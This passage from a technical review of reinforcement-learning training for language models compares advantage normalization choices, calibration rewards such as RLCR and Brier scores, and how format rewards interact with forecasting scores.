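| C²GSPG | Both | No |
| SCARL | Indifference to confidence | Yes |
| Test-time calibration learning | Indifference to confidence, without known answers | No |

### Choosing for the task

For probability forecasts, a trainer should use a proper score and leave out the division. All three direct comparisons favour leaving it out, and Ge and colleagues' argument for the division doesn't apply here. The smaller advantages needn't slow training much, because the AdamW optimizer largely cancels any constant change in gradient size. A trainer who wants a standard scale can divide by the standard deviation of a large batch of unrelated events.

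On right-or-wrong tasks, the choice to keep or drop the division should depend mainly on accuracy. The division may help when problems vary widely in difficulty and many remain unsolved, and it seems to matter little otherwise. No experiment shows that removing it would restore calibration. If users need to know when to doubt an answer, the trainer should reward calibrated confidence. RLCR has the best evidence for doing this with little loss of accuracy. The Brier term should weigh no more than the correctness bonus. Tests should include subjects outside the training data, where calibration is much weaker.

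If a model earns rewards for format or tool use as well as a forecasting score, leaving out the division exposes the difference in their scales. Reports of 0.6 and 0.7 differ by only 0.07 in Brier reward if the event happens, so a format reward of 1 would outweigh that difference at first. Once every response has the right format, they all earn the same format reward, and it drops out of the advantage. A large format reward is therefore safer than a small one, which the model may never learn to earn, as in the tool-calling experiment. GDPO's normalization suits the format reward, but the forecasting score should keep its own scale or use the batch's. No published experiment has tested that combination.
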